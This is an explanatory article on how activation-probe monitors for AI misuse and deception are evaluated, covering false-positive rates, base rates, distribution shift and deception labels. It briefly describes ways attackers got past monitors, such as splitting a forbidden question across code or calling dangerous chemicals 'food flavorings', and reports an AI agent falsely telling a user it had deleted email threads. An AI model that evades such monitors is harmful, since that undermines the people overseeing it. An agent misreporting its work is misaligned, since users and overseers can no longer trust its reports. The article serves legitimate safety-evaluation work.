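# Evaluating activation monitors at low false-positive rates and under distribution shift

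## What an activation monitor is and how its errors are counted

An activation monitor is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal states while the model runs and raises an alarm when they resemble states it learned to associate with misuse or deception. Developers use monitors in addition to training models to refuse harmful requests, because people keep finding ways around that training. Google runs them on its Gemini models and Anthropic on its Claude models. Nearly all traffic is harmless, so a monitor must very rarely flag harmless traffic while still catching the rare harmful cases.

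Monitors differ in what they are built to detect. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) targets requests for help with cyberattacks, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) targets requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) has a broader target, which is any interaction whose text indicates that significant harm might follow, including a user asking for medical advice. A case that a monitor should catch is a positive (a "harmful" case, for short), and every other case is a negative, or benign.

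### From activations to an alarm

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model holds a list of numbers for every token, often several thousand numbers long. These numbers are called activations. Ordinarily, only the next layer uses them. Anthropic describes activations as "used, then discarded" in a plain-language account of its classifiers.

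A probe is a small classifier trained on activations, and the usual kind is linear. If x₁ to x_d are the activations for one token at one layer, the probe computes

score = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d·x_d + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Training adjusts only the weights w and the offset b. The sigmoid function σ maps the weighted sum to a value between 0 and 1. To train the probe, a developer collects conversations labelled harmful or benign, runs them through the monitored model, saves the activations, and adjusts w and b until harmful examples score near 1 and benign ones near 0. The score may not be an accurate probability. McKenzie and colleagues found that their probes were imperfectly calibrated, so a score of 0.8 does not guarantee that four in five such cases are harmful.

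Monitors differ in which layers they read and in what they do to the activations before taking the weighted sum. McKenzie and colleagues read one layer of Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta. They chose layer 31 of 80 by cross-validation. Cunningham and colleagues join the activations of all layers into one long list. Some of the probes that Kramár and colleagues tried pass the activations through a small neural network before the weighted sum.

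Activation monitors are attractive because they add little computation. The monitored model already computes its activations in order to answer, so the only extra work is the probe's own arithmetic. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per token at each layer, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe reading every layer takes about 377,000 operations per token. One pass through Gemma 3 4B, a small language model that could serve as a separate text classifier, takes about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many. A monitor as capable as the model it watches needs even more, and Kramár and colleagues note that running one on every interaction could double the cost of the service.

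A linear probe gives one score per token, but an alarm applies to a whole message or conversation, so an aggregation rule combines the token scores into one. McKenzie and colleagues compared six such rules: the mean, the maximum, the last token's score, two weighted averages (one weighted by the probe's own scores, the other by a second set of learned weights), and the highest mean over any short window of consecutive tokens.

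The choice matters more than it may seem to. Suppose that a conversation of 1,000 tokens contains a harmful request 20 tokens long, and that the probe gives 0.9 to each of those 20 and 0.05 to all the rest. The mean is 0.067, which is hard to tell from an entirely harmless conversation. The maximum is 0.9, but a harmless conversation with a single stray token at 0.9 gets the same maximum. A ten-token window separates the two cases, since its highest mean is 0.9 for the real request and 0.135 for the stray token. (All three groups of researchers average the weighted sums before applying the sigmoid, which changes these figures but not the pattern.)

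An exponential moving average smooths token scores in a similar way while the model is still writing. At each token, the new average is α times the current score plus (1 − α) times the old average, and the conversation's score is the highest value the average reaches. Kramár and colleagues tested a version with α = 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe with a 16-token window but switched to a moving average for live use because it requires storing only one number between tokens. A system can use the running score to stop an answer partway through.

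Some probes aggregate before they score. The linear probes in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026), for example, collapse all the tokens' activations into one list and then take the weighted sum. The order makes no difference with a mean, but it matters with a maximum because the largest value of each activation may come from a different token. Two monitors that both use "max" may therefore give the same text different scores.

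Finally, the monitor compares its score with a threshold and flags the case if the score reaches it. One way to set the threshold is to score a calibration set, a collection of benign cases kept apart from the training and test data, and pick the score that only a chosen share of them reach. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) studies thresholds set this way to flag 1% of benign prompts. Kramár and colleagues instead chose the threshold with the lowest weighted sum of errors. They gave a weight of 50 to false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 to missed attacks, and 2 to false alarms on hard negatives, which are benign requests that resemble attacks, such as a question about how a famous data breach happened. The weights reflect a judgement that a false alarm on ordinary traffic is far worse than one on a hard negative.

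### Counting the errors

The table lists ten invented conversations, five harmful and five benign, from highest score to lowest. Each row shows the results when the threshold is set at that row's score, so the monitor flags that conversation and every one above it.

| Score | Conversation | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | harmful | 20% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.80 | harmful | 40% | 0% | 100% |
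| 0.70 | benign | 40% | 20% | 67% |
| 0.60 | harmful | 60% | 20% | 75% |
| 0.50 | one harmful, one benign | 80% | 40% | 67% |
| 0.40 | benign | 80% | 60% | 57% |
| 0.30 | harmful | 100% | 60% | 63% |
| 0.20 | benign | 100% | 80% | 56% |
| 0.10 | benign | 100% | 100% | 50% |

With the threshold at 0.60, the monitor flags four conversations. Three are harmful (true positives) and one is benign (a false positive). It passes two harmful conversations (false negatives) and four benign ones (true negatives). These four counts make up the confusion table, and the usual measures are ratios computed from them. The true-positive rate, or recall, is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags, here 3 of 5. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign cases that it flags, here 1 of 5. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful, here 3 of 4. FPR and precision are easy to confuse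 because both depend on the number of false positives, but FPR is a share of benign cases and precision is a share of flagged cases, so an FPR of 1% does not mean that 1% of flagged cases are benign.

Shire and Kim call the pair of rates at the threshold in use the operating point. Plotting recall against FPR for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and each row of the table is one point on it. The area under the curve, the AUROC, condenses all the points into one number. It has a second meaning that is often easier to work with, which Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, writes as

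AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻),

where S⁺ is the score of a randomly drawn harmful case and S⁻ that of a benign one. The ten conversations make 25 such pairs. The harmful case scores higher in 19 of them and ties in one, so the AUROC is 19.5 / 25 = 0.78. Scores assigned at random would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

That formula doesn't include a threshold. Gao points out that an operator deploys a score, an aggregation rule and a threshold, but the AUROC measures only how well the score ranks cases.

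### When harm is rare

Half of the ten invented conversations were harmful. Test sets often have the same balance, and McKenzie and colleagues sampled theirs to be exactly half high-stakes. Harmful conversations are much rarer in live traffic. Suppose that 100 of 1,000,000 conversations are harmful and that a monitor catches 80 of them. At an FPR of 1%, it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 benign conversations, so only 80 of its 10,079 alarms are real, a precision of 0.8%. If the FPR were 0.05% and the monitor still caught 80, there would be about 500 false alarms, and precision would rise only to about 14%.

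The general formula, which *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives for rare events of any kind, is

precision = p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR),

where p is the base rate, the share of all cases that are harmful, and TPR is the recall. On a balanced test set, recall of 80% and an FPR of 1% yield a precision of almost 99%. The same monitor with the same two rates has a precision of 0.8% in the traffic above, and only p has changed. For half of its alarms to be real there, the FPR would have to fall to about 0.008%, or one benign conversation in 12,500.

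The example favors the stricter monitor by holding recall at 80% while the FPR falls twentyfold. Raising the threshold on a given monitor can lower recall but never raise it.

Recall, FPR and the ROC curve do not depend on the base rate, so they are convenient for comparing monitors across test sets, but an operator cannot tell from them alone how many alarms will be real. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) credits Saito and Rehmsmeier with demonstrating this in 2015. Accuracy is misleading here because a monitor that never raised an alarm would classify 99.99% of the million conversations correctly.

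*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) reports measured results that show the same effect in milder form. Its probe is meant to detect calls in which an AI agent leaks something it should not. The probe catches 31 of 38 leaking calls and flags 5.5% of the calls in episodes where the agent refuses. Only 24% of the calls it flags are real leaks, and leaks were presumably far more common in that test than they would be in ordinary use.

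### What a false alarm costs

How many false alarms an operator can tolerate depends on what an alarm does. If it blocks the user, a false alarm blocks someone who did nothing wrong. Anthropic's Fable models are a current example of a system in which classifiers check every request. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, most flagged requests go to a less capable model, which stays in place until the user switches back. If the user has turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead. In some categories, users pay for a blocked request even if the block came before any answer. A web page or file that the user didn't write can also trigger a block. The help page does not specify whether these classifiers read activations, but the effect on the user would be the same either way.

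Together, these errors create a commercial problem. The launch announcement for Fable 5, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, reported that more than 95% of sessions had no switch, so switches, whether right or wrong, could have occurred in almost one session in twenty. By August, Anthropic had changed its biology safeguards to cut switches in that area by about 85%. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that questions about lab results and symptoms, among others, should now get through. The founder of a company that routes requests between models told Axios, for *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), that his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. With the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic still chose to block some benign uses as a safety margin.

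A false alarm does much less harm if it only sends the case to review. When the reviewer is a larger classifier, the user notices nothing and the operator pays for some computation. McKenzie and colleagues therefore accept far higher false-positive rates for a monitor whose alarms trigger further analysis than for one whose alarms reach users. With human review, the harm from a false alarm is somewhere between these two cases. At five minutes each, reviewers would need about 830 hours to read the 9,999 false alarms in the example, and about 42 hours to read the 500. Reviewers who see almost nothing but false alarms may also start to dismiss real ones.

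An FPR means little without its alarm unit, which is whatever a single false alarm disrupts for the operator, such as a message, a session or a task. Gao observes that operators deal with false alarms per task or per trajectory (an agent's whole run of steps), while researchers usually count them per row of a dataset. A monitor has many chances to interrupt a task with many steps.

### Distribution shift

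All of these figures come from a particular set of test cases, but a monitor in use runs on other data. Any difference between that data and the data used to build the monitor is a distribution shift. Probes are known to be vulnerable to such shifts. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts how Azaria and Mitchell trained probes in 2023 to predict whether a statement is true, and how Levinstein and Herrmann then showed that such probes fail on changes as simple as a negation. Marks and Tegmark suggested that the probes may have picked up features that were only correlated with truth in the training data. Such a correlation can disappear when the data change.

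A distribution shift can harm a monitor in two ways. It can change the ranking, so that harmful cases no longer score above benign ones and the AUROC falls. It can also move scores past a fixed threshold. If every score in the table of ten conversations rises by 0.10 and the threshold stays at 0.60, the AUROC is still 0.78 because the order is unchanged, but the FPR doubles from 20% to 40%.

Five sources of shift recur in work on activation monitors. The inputs can change in length, language, subject or number of turns. Kramár and colleagues, for example, trained most of their probes on short prompts and tested them on some that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The monitored model can also change, when a developer fine-tunes it or replaces it with a new version but keeps the old probe. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) describes the usual result of fine-tuning as drift,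 in which the signal is still present in the new activations but the probe's fixed weights no longer align with it.

A change of data source is harder to avoid, because real examples of misuse are scarce and private. McKenzie and colleagues trained on conversations generated by OpenAI's GPT-4o and tested mostly on material from real settings, such as medical records. The author of the text can also differ between training and use. A deception monitor should detect the model's own lies (on-policy text), but a researcher who has few of those may have the model read deceptive passages that someone else wrote (off-policy text). The model's internal states may differ between reading a lie and telling one.

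Attack differs from the other four kinds of shift because someone chooses it on purpose. Cunningham and colleagues describe attackers who scattered a forbidden question across the functions of a computer program, or had the model call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings". An adaptive attacker sees how each attempt fares against the defended system and adjusts the next one, so past attacks may be quite unlike the ones a monitor will face.

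## Four views of what counts as evidence that a monitor works

Researchers agree on how to compute a monitor's recall, false-positive rate and AUROC, but disagree about which results show that the monitor works. Four views recur, partly because some researchers propose new probes, others audit them, and a few run them on a commercial service.

### Good ranking on varied data, for a cheap first filter

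The first view goes back at least to *Activation Monitoring* (Patel and Wang, 2024), which compared simple probes with classifiers that read the conversation as text. The probes were competitive in accuracy, false-positive rate and generalisation. The two kinds of monitor also made uncorrelated errors, which is a reason to use both. If each missed 20% of harmful cases and the misses were independent, only 4% would get past both. However, an operator who acts on either alarm also gets the false alarms of both.

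McKenzie and colleagues built on this by arguing for tests on varied data. They tested their probes on six datasets that differed from the synthetic conversations GPT-4o had written for training, including records of tool use and hostile prompts in several languages. To estimate how much performance a developer loses when real examples are scarce, they compared a probe trained only on synthetic data with one also trained on deployment data. They removed training examples that a simple word-counting classifier found too easy, so that the probe could not succeed by spotting words such as "emergency". A probe that still ranks cases well on all six datasets has probably learned something more general than GPT-4o's writing style. However, GPT-4o also labelled the test sets, and the researchers acknowledge that their probes may have learned its particular criteria for high stakes. Human annotators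 mostly agreed with its labels.

AUROC suits this purpose because the right threshold for a first filter depends on how much further checking the operator can do, and a researcher cannot know that in advance. The filter doesn't have to be very accurate, because its false alarms only lead to a further check. McKenzie and colleagues also found that adding a second monitor improved the results even when that monitor was worse than the probe, because the two made different mistakes. In a plain-language post about the work, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues describe the aim as defence in depth, with several imperfect monitors each catching some of what the others miss. They imagine running 50 or more probes at once, each trained on a different concept, because probes take so little compute.

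They do not claim that a probe can work alone. Their best probe caught fewer than half of the high-stakes cases at an FPR of 1%, which they considered too few for a monitor whose false alarms reach users. They also warn that targeted attacks can fool probes, so operators should not rely on a single probe for critical decisions.

### A locked threshold, tested on the unit where alarms cost something

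Gao holds that only a test of a monitor's alarms can show that the monitor is fit for use. The test must use a threshold fixed in advance and count alarms in the right unit.

A locked threshold is one the researcher fixes before seeing the test results. An operator has to set the threshold before the traffic arrives, whereas a researcher with finished test results can find the point on the ROC curve where the false-positive rate is exactly 1% and read off the recall. To match the operator's situation, Gao sets the threshold on a calibration set, runs the test once and reports the resulting false-positive rate and recall.

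The argument about the unit is arithmetical. Suppose that a monitor wrongly flags 5% of an agent's harmless steps and that every task has ten steps. If the errors are independent, the share of harmless tasks with at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − 0.05)¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

If each task sets off the monitor at every step or at none, the share of tasks interrupted is 5%. If no task has more than one false alarm, it is 50%. All three cases have the same false-positive rate per step, so step-by-step testing cannot show how many tasks the monitor will interrupt.

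*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* supports the same conclusion. During development, its probe caught most of the leaking calls at a threshold where about 5% of individual control calls raised an alarm. When the threshold was set so that about 5% of whole control episodes raised an alarm, the probe caught only about a third of the leaking episodes before the first leak.

Gao sorts claims about monitors into three levels, each of which requires everything below it:

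1. Representation accessibility means that a probe can read information about the target from the activations. Good ranking on held-out cases is enough, provided that the researcher froze the probe beforehand.
2. Restricted predictive value means that the activations improve on what a capable monitor can predict from the visible text at the same moment. The researcher must show a gain over such a monitor that is too large to be chance, and must treat related cases as a group when working out the uncertainty.
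3. Alarm-policy validity means that the alarms themselves meet a stated standard. This requires a fixed aggregation rule, a threshold locked on independent data, the false-positive rate and recall that actually resulted, enough harmful cases to measure recall, a check that the calibration data resemble the test data, and a statement of what alarms cost.

The second level includes the word "restricted" because an ideal reader of the text could do at least as well as the best probe. Let O be all the text that the model has processed so far and A the model's activations. A frozen model computes A from O, so A = f(O) for some fixed function f. Any rule h that a probe applies to the activations is therefore also a rule applied to the text, h(f(O)). Real text monitors are far from ideal, so a probe can still beat them. This would show that the probe extracts the information better than that monitor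 does, but not that the activations contain information missing from the text.

Suppose a probe ranks harmful agent tasks well above benign ones, but a good text classifier does so equally well. This evidence supports only the first level. A clear improvement from adding the probe to the classifier would support the second. To reach the third, the researcher still has to fix a threshold and show that the combined monitor catches enough harmful tasks without interrupting too many benign ones.

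Even a valid alarm may not do any good, so Gao treats the benefit of intervening as a separate question. Gao cites earlier work in which interventions by a critic with an AUROC of 0.94 could make agents less successful. None of the four monitoring tasks that Gao audited reached the third level, and two reached only the first. Gao does not conclude that activation monitors fail in general, and accepts that a probe that takes little compute can be useful as part of a larger system.

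Shire and Kim apply the same reasoning to a monitor that is already in use. An update to the monitored model can shift scores past the threshold while leaving their order almost unchanged, so a check based on AUROC will miss the change. They advise operators to run stored benign prompts through the model after every update and count how many reach the threshold. This check should use the operator's own target false-positive rate, since a threshold that still works after an update at a 5% target may not work at 1%.

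### For deception, confident labels come first

Calculating recall, FPR or AUROC requires knowing which cases are harmful. A reader can often tell from a transcript whether a user asked for help with a weapon, but deception is much harder to identify because it depends on what the model believes and is trying to achieve. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers do not yet have examples of strategic deception that they can label with confidence. Strategic deception here means that an AI system systematically tries to create a false belief in order to bring about some outcome.

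Their underlying reason is that beliefs, desires and actions explain one another, so someone who knows two of them can often work out the third. People know roughly what animals want, so they can infer what an animal believes from what it does. With a language model, both the beliefs and the desires are uncertain. A false answer may be a lie, a trained reflex, part of a role the model is playing, or a sincere statement of something the prompt led it to believe.

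Bad labels can make a probe look better or worse than it is. A probe that recognises role-play could score very well on a test set full of role-play and miss real deception. Smith and colleagues point out that a perfect detector of strategic deception might not respond to reflexes, and would then score poorly on a test made of them. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives an example of the first problem. Probes trained to tell honest instructions from deceptive ones did not consistently rank actual lying in the model's own responses. They could still separate the two kinds of instruction when the response made no claim that could be a lie. A high score may therefore show only that a probe recognises the instruction.

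Researchers have proposed ways around this. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) recommends training separate probes for narrow, well-defined kinds of deception. This makes it clearer what a label is supposed to mean but doesn't settle what the model believed. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tries to establish the belief first. It asks a multiple-choice question in a neutral setting and keeps the question only if the model gives the same answer ten times out of ten. It then adds a hint that pushes the model towards another answer, and labels the changed answer as deceptive. Smith and colleagues' doubt would still apply if the hint changed what the model believed.

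Smith and colleagues accept that a detector trained on simple cases may work on strategic deception. They argue, however, that nobody can currently test whether it does, and that a developer would want good evidence before pausing a deployment because of an alarm.

### The whole system, on real traffic and under attack

Cunningham and colleagues judge a probe by what it contributes to a complete defence, because users and attackers encounter the probe only as part of that defence. In their production system, the probe watches every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier. The final score is a weighted combination of the probe's and the classifier's scores. The probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic, but the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Treating every probe flag as a refusal would therefore overstate how often the system refuses users by about a hundredfold.

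These rates come from a month of live traffic in a shadow deployment, which normally means that a system scores conversations without acting on them. Live traffic is unlabeled, but if the system flags 0.05% of queries, at most 0.05% of queries can be false alarms. The flag rate does not measure how much harm the system missed.

Cunningham and colleagues rely on people who try to break the system as evidence, because success against a fixed set of old attacks may not last. They recorded how many attempts and hours it took to find a serious weakness, which they defined as an attack that got harmful answers to more than five of eight test questions. Each of those answers had to be at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer, according to a grading rubric.

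The requirement for detail matters because disguising a request can also confuse the model. One disguise cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions from 74% to 32%. An attacker who gets past the monitor but receives a useless answer gains little, yet a test of the monitor alone would count the missed request as a failure.

A whole-system test requires live traffic and skilled attackers, which few outside researchers have. When an attack fails, it may also be hard to tell whether the probe, the larger classifier or the model's own training stopped it.

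### Where the views fit together and where they part

Much of the apparent conflict disappears when each claim is matched to its evidence. McKenzie and colleagues claim that a probe is a useful first filter, and Gao sets conditions for a stronger claim, which McKenzie and colleagues do not make. Cunningham and colleagues also used a fixed test set while designing their probe. They compared designs on about 7,000 recorded attack exchanges, with thresholds set to refuse 0.1% of conversations in a public chatbot dataset, and then tested the complete system.

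Gao's conditions can apply to the final decision of a larger system as well as to a single probe. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) note that developers often pair probes with a language model because probes alone are less accurate. They built a more accurate probe and set its threshold to flag at most 5% of benign traces (whole recorded sessions). Their false-positive rate is therefore measured per trace, while their recall is measured per chunk, which is a single request, action or explanation within a session.

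The problem with deception labels limits all the other approaches. If ordinary traffic contains almost no strategic deception, an operator can fix a threshold and measure how often a deception monitor interrupts honest work, but not the monitor's recall. Attack tests can't easily measure recall either, because a grader can check whether an answer about weapons is detailed but can't check a model's intentions in the same way.

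The remaining disagreements come down to these questions:

- How much does a high AUROC tell an operator who can accept very few false alarms?
- How many benign cases must a researcher test before claiming a low false-positive rate?
- Must the probe meet the false-positive target by itself, or is it enough that the whole system does?
- Does a threshold still hold when the inputs change, or when the developer updates the monitored model?
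- Do results on synthetic conversations carry over to real traffic?
- Can deceptive text that someone else wrote stand in for a model's own lies, and how can anyone be confident of the labels?
- How much does success against known attacks reveal about attackers who adapt?

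## Why a high AUROC can go with few detections at a low false-positive rate

An AUROC of 0.95 means that a random harmful case scores higher than a random benign one 95% of the time. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a monitor with that AUROC may catch most harmful cases or very few.

### What AUROC averages over

The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the monitor's average recall over all false-positive rates from 0% to 100%. Recall at a 40% false-positive rate therefore counts as much as recall at 1%, even though nobody would run a monitor that flags 40% of harmless conversations. Rates below 1% take up one hundredth of the axis, so they can add at most 0.01 to the area. A monitor that caught no harmful conversations at false-positive rates below 1% and all of them at higher rates would have an AUROC of 0.99.

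More generally, if recall is r at a false-positive rate of f, then

AUROC ≤ 1 − f·(1 − r),

because recall is at most r to the left of f and at most 1 to the right. An AUROC therefore guarantees 50% recall at an FPR of 1% only if it is at least 0.995. For the same guarantee at 0.1%, it would have to be at least 0.9995.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, prove an equivalent formula for AUROC that makes it easier to see which cases lower it. The AUROC equals 1 minus the average false-positive rate when the threshold is set at each harmful case's score in turn. In the earlier table of ten conversations, the harmful ones scored 0.85, 0.80, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.30. The false-positive rates at those thresholds are 0%, 0%, 20%, 30% (counting the tie as half) and 60%. Their average is 22%, so the AUROC is 0.78. More than half of the shortfall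 from 1 comes from the harmful conversation that scored 0.30, which an operator could catch only by flagging 60% of benign conversations.

McDermott and colleagues also prove that correcting the order of two neighbouring cases raises the AUROC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking. If the benign conversation at 0.70 and the harmful one at 0.60 trade places, the AUROC rises to 0.82, and the monitor can catch three harmful conversations without a false alarm instead of two. Swapping only the benign conversation at 0.40 and the harmful one at 0.30 also raises the AUROC to 0.82, but the monitor still catches only two without a false alarm.

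### Three monitors with the same AUROC

How far recall can vary at a fixed AUROC is easiest to work out when scores follow normal distributions (bell curves). Let benign scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let harmful scores have mean d and standard deviation s. The difference between a random harmful score and a random benign one is then also normal, with mean d and variance 1 + s². The AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive:

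AUROC = Φ(d / √(1 + s²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z. For a false-positive rate of f, the threshold must be t = Φ⁻¹(1 − f), which is 2.33 when f is 1%. Recall is the share of harmful scores above it:

recall = Φ((d − t) / s).

An online textbook gives the same formula, in slightly different notation, in *Chapter 6 Binormal model*.

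The AUROC is 0.95 whenever d = 1.645·√(1 + s²). The table compares three monitors that meet this condition, named for how widely their harmful scores spread relative to the benign ones. The last two rows use measures explained below.

| Measure | Wide (s = 2, d = 3.68) | Equal (s = 1, d = 2.33) | Narrow (s = 0.5, d = 1.84) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Recall at 20% FPR | 92% | 93% | 98% |
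| Recall at 10% FPR | 88% | 85% | 87% |
| Recall at 5% FPR | 85% | 75% | 65% |
| Recall at 1% FPR | 75% | 50% | 16% |
| Recall at 0.1% FPR | 62% | 22% | 0.6% |
| Partial AUROC up to 10% FPR, rescaled | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Precision at 1% FPR if 1 case in 10,000 is harmful | 0.74% | 0.50% | 0.16% |

At an FPR of 10%, the three monitors have almost the same recall. At 1%, the wide monitor catches more than four times as many harmful cases as the narrow one, and at 0.1% about a hundred times as many. The narrow monitor makes up the lost area under the ROC curve with higher recall at false-positive rates above 10%, where the extra recall is of no use to an operator.

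Many of the wide monitor's harmful cases are blatant and score far above nearly all benign ones. The narrow monitor gives all harmful cases moderately high scores, above most benign cases but below the highest-scoring ones, so a strict threshold misses nearly all harmful cases.

The assumption that scores are normally distributed is less restrictive than it looks, because the ROC curve depends only on the order of the scores (Parodi, Verda and colleagues, 2022, *The clinical meaning of the area under a receiver operating characteristic curve*). The model therefore covers any scores that a single order-preserving rescaling would make normal in both groups. Real scores may still not fit the model, particularly at the extremes.

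### A measured example

In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) found a similar collapse in recall with a probe for dishonest reports by AI agents. They gave agents everyday tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment apps, and added pressures that could lead to a false report, such as a corrupted file or an order that conflicted with the user's request. In one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its quota of email queries, deleted nothing, and told the user that it had deleted every eligible thread. A language model compared each agent's reports with the record of what the agent had seen and done. It labelled a report as falsification if the agent made an explicit claim that the record contradicted.

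Zhang and colleagues built the probe by running the transcripts through GLM-4.7-Flash, an open-weight model, and training a linear classifier on its activations at layer 27. Each run's score was its highest token score. They tested the probe on 332 runs by Gemini models, 37 of which contained a falsification.

The probe had an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set to flag 5% of neutral turns, it caught all 37 falsifying runs. At 2% it caught 21 (56.8%), and at 1% only 7 (18.9%). Thirty of the 37 runs therefore scored between the 5% and 1% thresholds, clustered much like the narrow monitor's harmful cases. A broader version, which also flagged concealment or evasive wording, had an AUROC of 0.943 and caught 29, 14 and 7 of 39 runs at the same three rates.

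Even these results may overstate the probe's performance, because the false-positive rate is measured per turn and recall is measured per run. Runs in the benchmark averaged 16 turns. If errors were independent, an honest run of that length would have a 15% chance of at least one false alarm at a 1% false-positive rate per turn. An operator who could accept false alarms in only 1% of honest runs would probably need a higher threshold, and would catch fewer falsifications.

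The sample is also small. With 7 detections out of 37, the 95% confidence interval for recall is about 9% to 34%. But the fall from 37 detections to 7 is too large to be due to chance, and other researchers have found the same problem. McKenzie and colleagues' best probe caught fewer than half of high-stakes cases at an FPR of 1%, and Gao reports an agent monitor with an AUROC of 0.92 that caught nothing at its strictest threshold.

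### What the alternatives measure and what they hide

Recall at a fixed low FPR is the most direct alternative. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) argues for using it to evaluate privacy attacks that try to determine whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Many earlier papers had reported results equivalent to false-positive rates between 3% and 40%, which the paper describes as too high to be practically meaningful. One established attack identified no training records at an FPR of 0.1%.

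Recall at a single FPR can make a monitor look poor or respectable, depending on which FPR the researcher chooses. The narrow monitor's recall is 16% at an FPR of 1% and 65% at 5%. The privacy paper accepts a single point for quick comparisons but recommends reporting the full ROC curve as well.

Partial AUROC averages recall over a range of low false-positive rates instead of picking one. *LeakBoost* (2026), another paper on privacy attacks, argues that this makes it more stable than recall at a single point. The raw area is hard to read because its maximum depends on the range, so researchers usually rescale it. MedCalc, a statistics program, uses a formula published by McClish in 1989:

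rescaled area = ½ · (1 + (area − chance area) / (perfect area − chance area)).

For false-positive rates up to 10%, the area under the curve is 0.1 for a perfect monitor and 0.005 for chance. Rescaling maps these areas to 1 and 0.5, the same values as in the full AUROC. This can make a result look better than it is. For example, a value of 0.78 corresponds to an average recall of 58% over the range. Partial AUROC can also hide a collapse in recall at stricter thresholds, because nine tenths of the range lies above an FPR of 1%. The narrow monitor's score of 0.78 is only modestly below the wide monitor's 0.91, but at an FPR of 1% their recalls are 16% and 75%.

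A ROC curve with a logarithmic FPR axis shows that collapse, because the range from 0.1% to 1% is as wide as the range from 1% to 10%. The curve doesn't show how few benign cases may determine its left end. With 750 benign cases, the lowest false-positive rate above zero is 0.13%, and a single case determines where the curve starts. A logarithmic axis also cannot include zero, so the plot cannot properly show detections made without any false alarms.

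Precision at an assumed base rate is the easiest measure for an operator to interpret, but it doesn't account for missed cases. A monitor that raised one correct alarm and missed everything else would have a precision of 100%. Precision also depends on the base rate, which is a guess. When false alarms greatly outnumber real ones, the two are roughly proportional, so a guess that is ten times too high makes precision look about ten times too high.

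Some researchers prefer the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) because they think it suits data with few positives. McDermott and colleagues show that having few positives doesn't by itself justify this choice. AUPRC gives more weight than AUROC to errors among the highest-scoring cases, which is appropriate when false alarms are especially harmful, whether or not positives are rare. However, it can favor improvements for groups in which positives are common over those for other groups. In monitoring, this could mean better detection in one language and worse detection in another.

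Cost-weighted error puts both kinds of mistake on one scale:

cost per case = (cost of a false alarm)·(1 − p)·FPR + (cost of a miss)·p·(1 − recall),

where p is the base rate. Kramár and colleagues' weighted sum of errors is a version of this. The result can depend entirely on the weights. Suppose that 100 of 1,000,000 conversations are harmful and the operator runs the equal monitor at an FPR of 1%, which produces 9,999 false alarms and 50 misses. If a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, the total cost is about 15,000, which is worse than the 10,000 for running no monitor at all. If a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, the monitor reduces the cost from 100,000 to about 60,000. Gao, for example, had no measurements of what reviewing or blocking a case costs. An operator who has to guess them should at least show how the result changes with the guess.

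### When the choice of measure changes the winner

Two monitors rarely have the same AUROC, so the more practical worry is that the one with the higher AUROC will detect less at a low false-positive rate. Alfano and colleagues compared their Iris Cyber Probe with three general-purpose language models prompted to score requests for harmfulness. They used material from CyberSecEval, Meta's collection of security tests, with 1,000 harmful requests about known attack techniques and 750 benign security requests.

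| Monitor | AUROC | Partial AUROC up to 10% FPR, rescaled | Recall at a preset threshold | FPR at that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Cyber Probe | 0.962 | 0.867 | 67.6% | 2.00% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.957 | 0.889 | 62.2% | 0.27% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.953 | 0.893 | 52.7% | 0.13% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.948 | 0.877 | 57.6% | 0.13% |

The probe has the highest AUROC and the lowest partial AUROC. Its partial area corresponds to an average recall of about 75% at false-positive rates up to 10%, compared with about 80% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. This reversal is only suggestive, because the partial areas have standard errors (their typical variation between samples) of around 0.01, and the probe trails Kimi K3 by only that much. Its AUROC lead over GLM-5.3 Flash could also be due to sampling variation.

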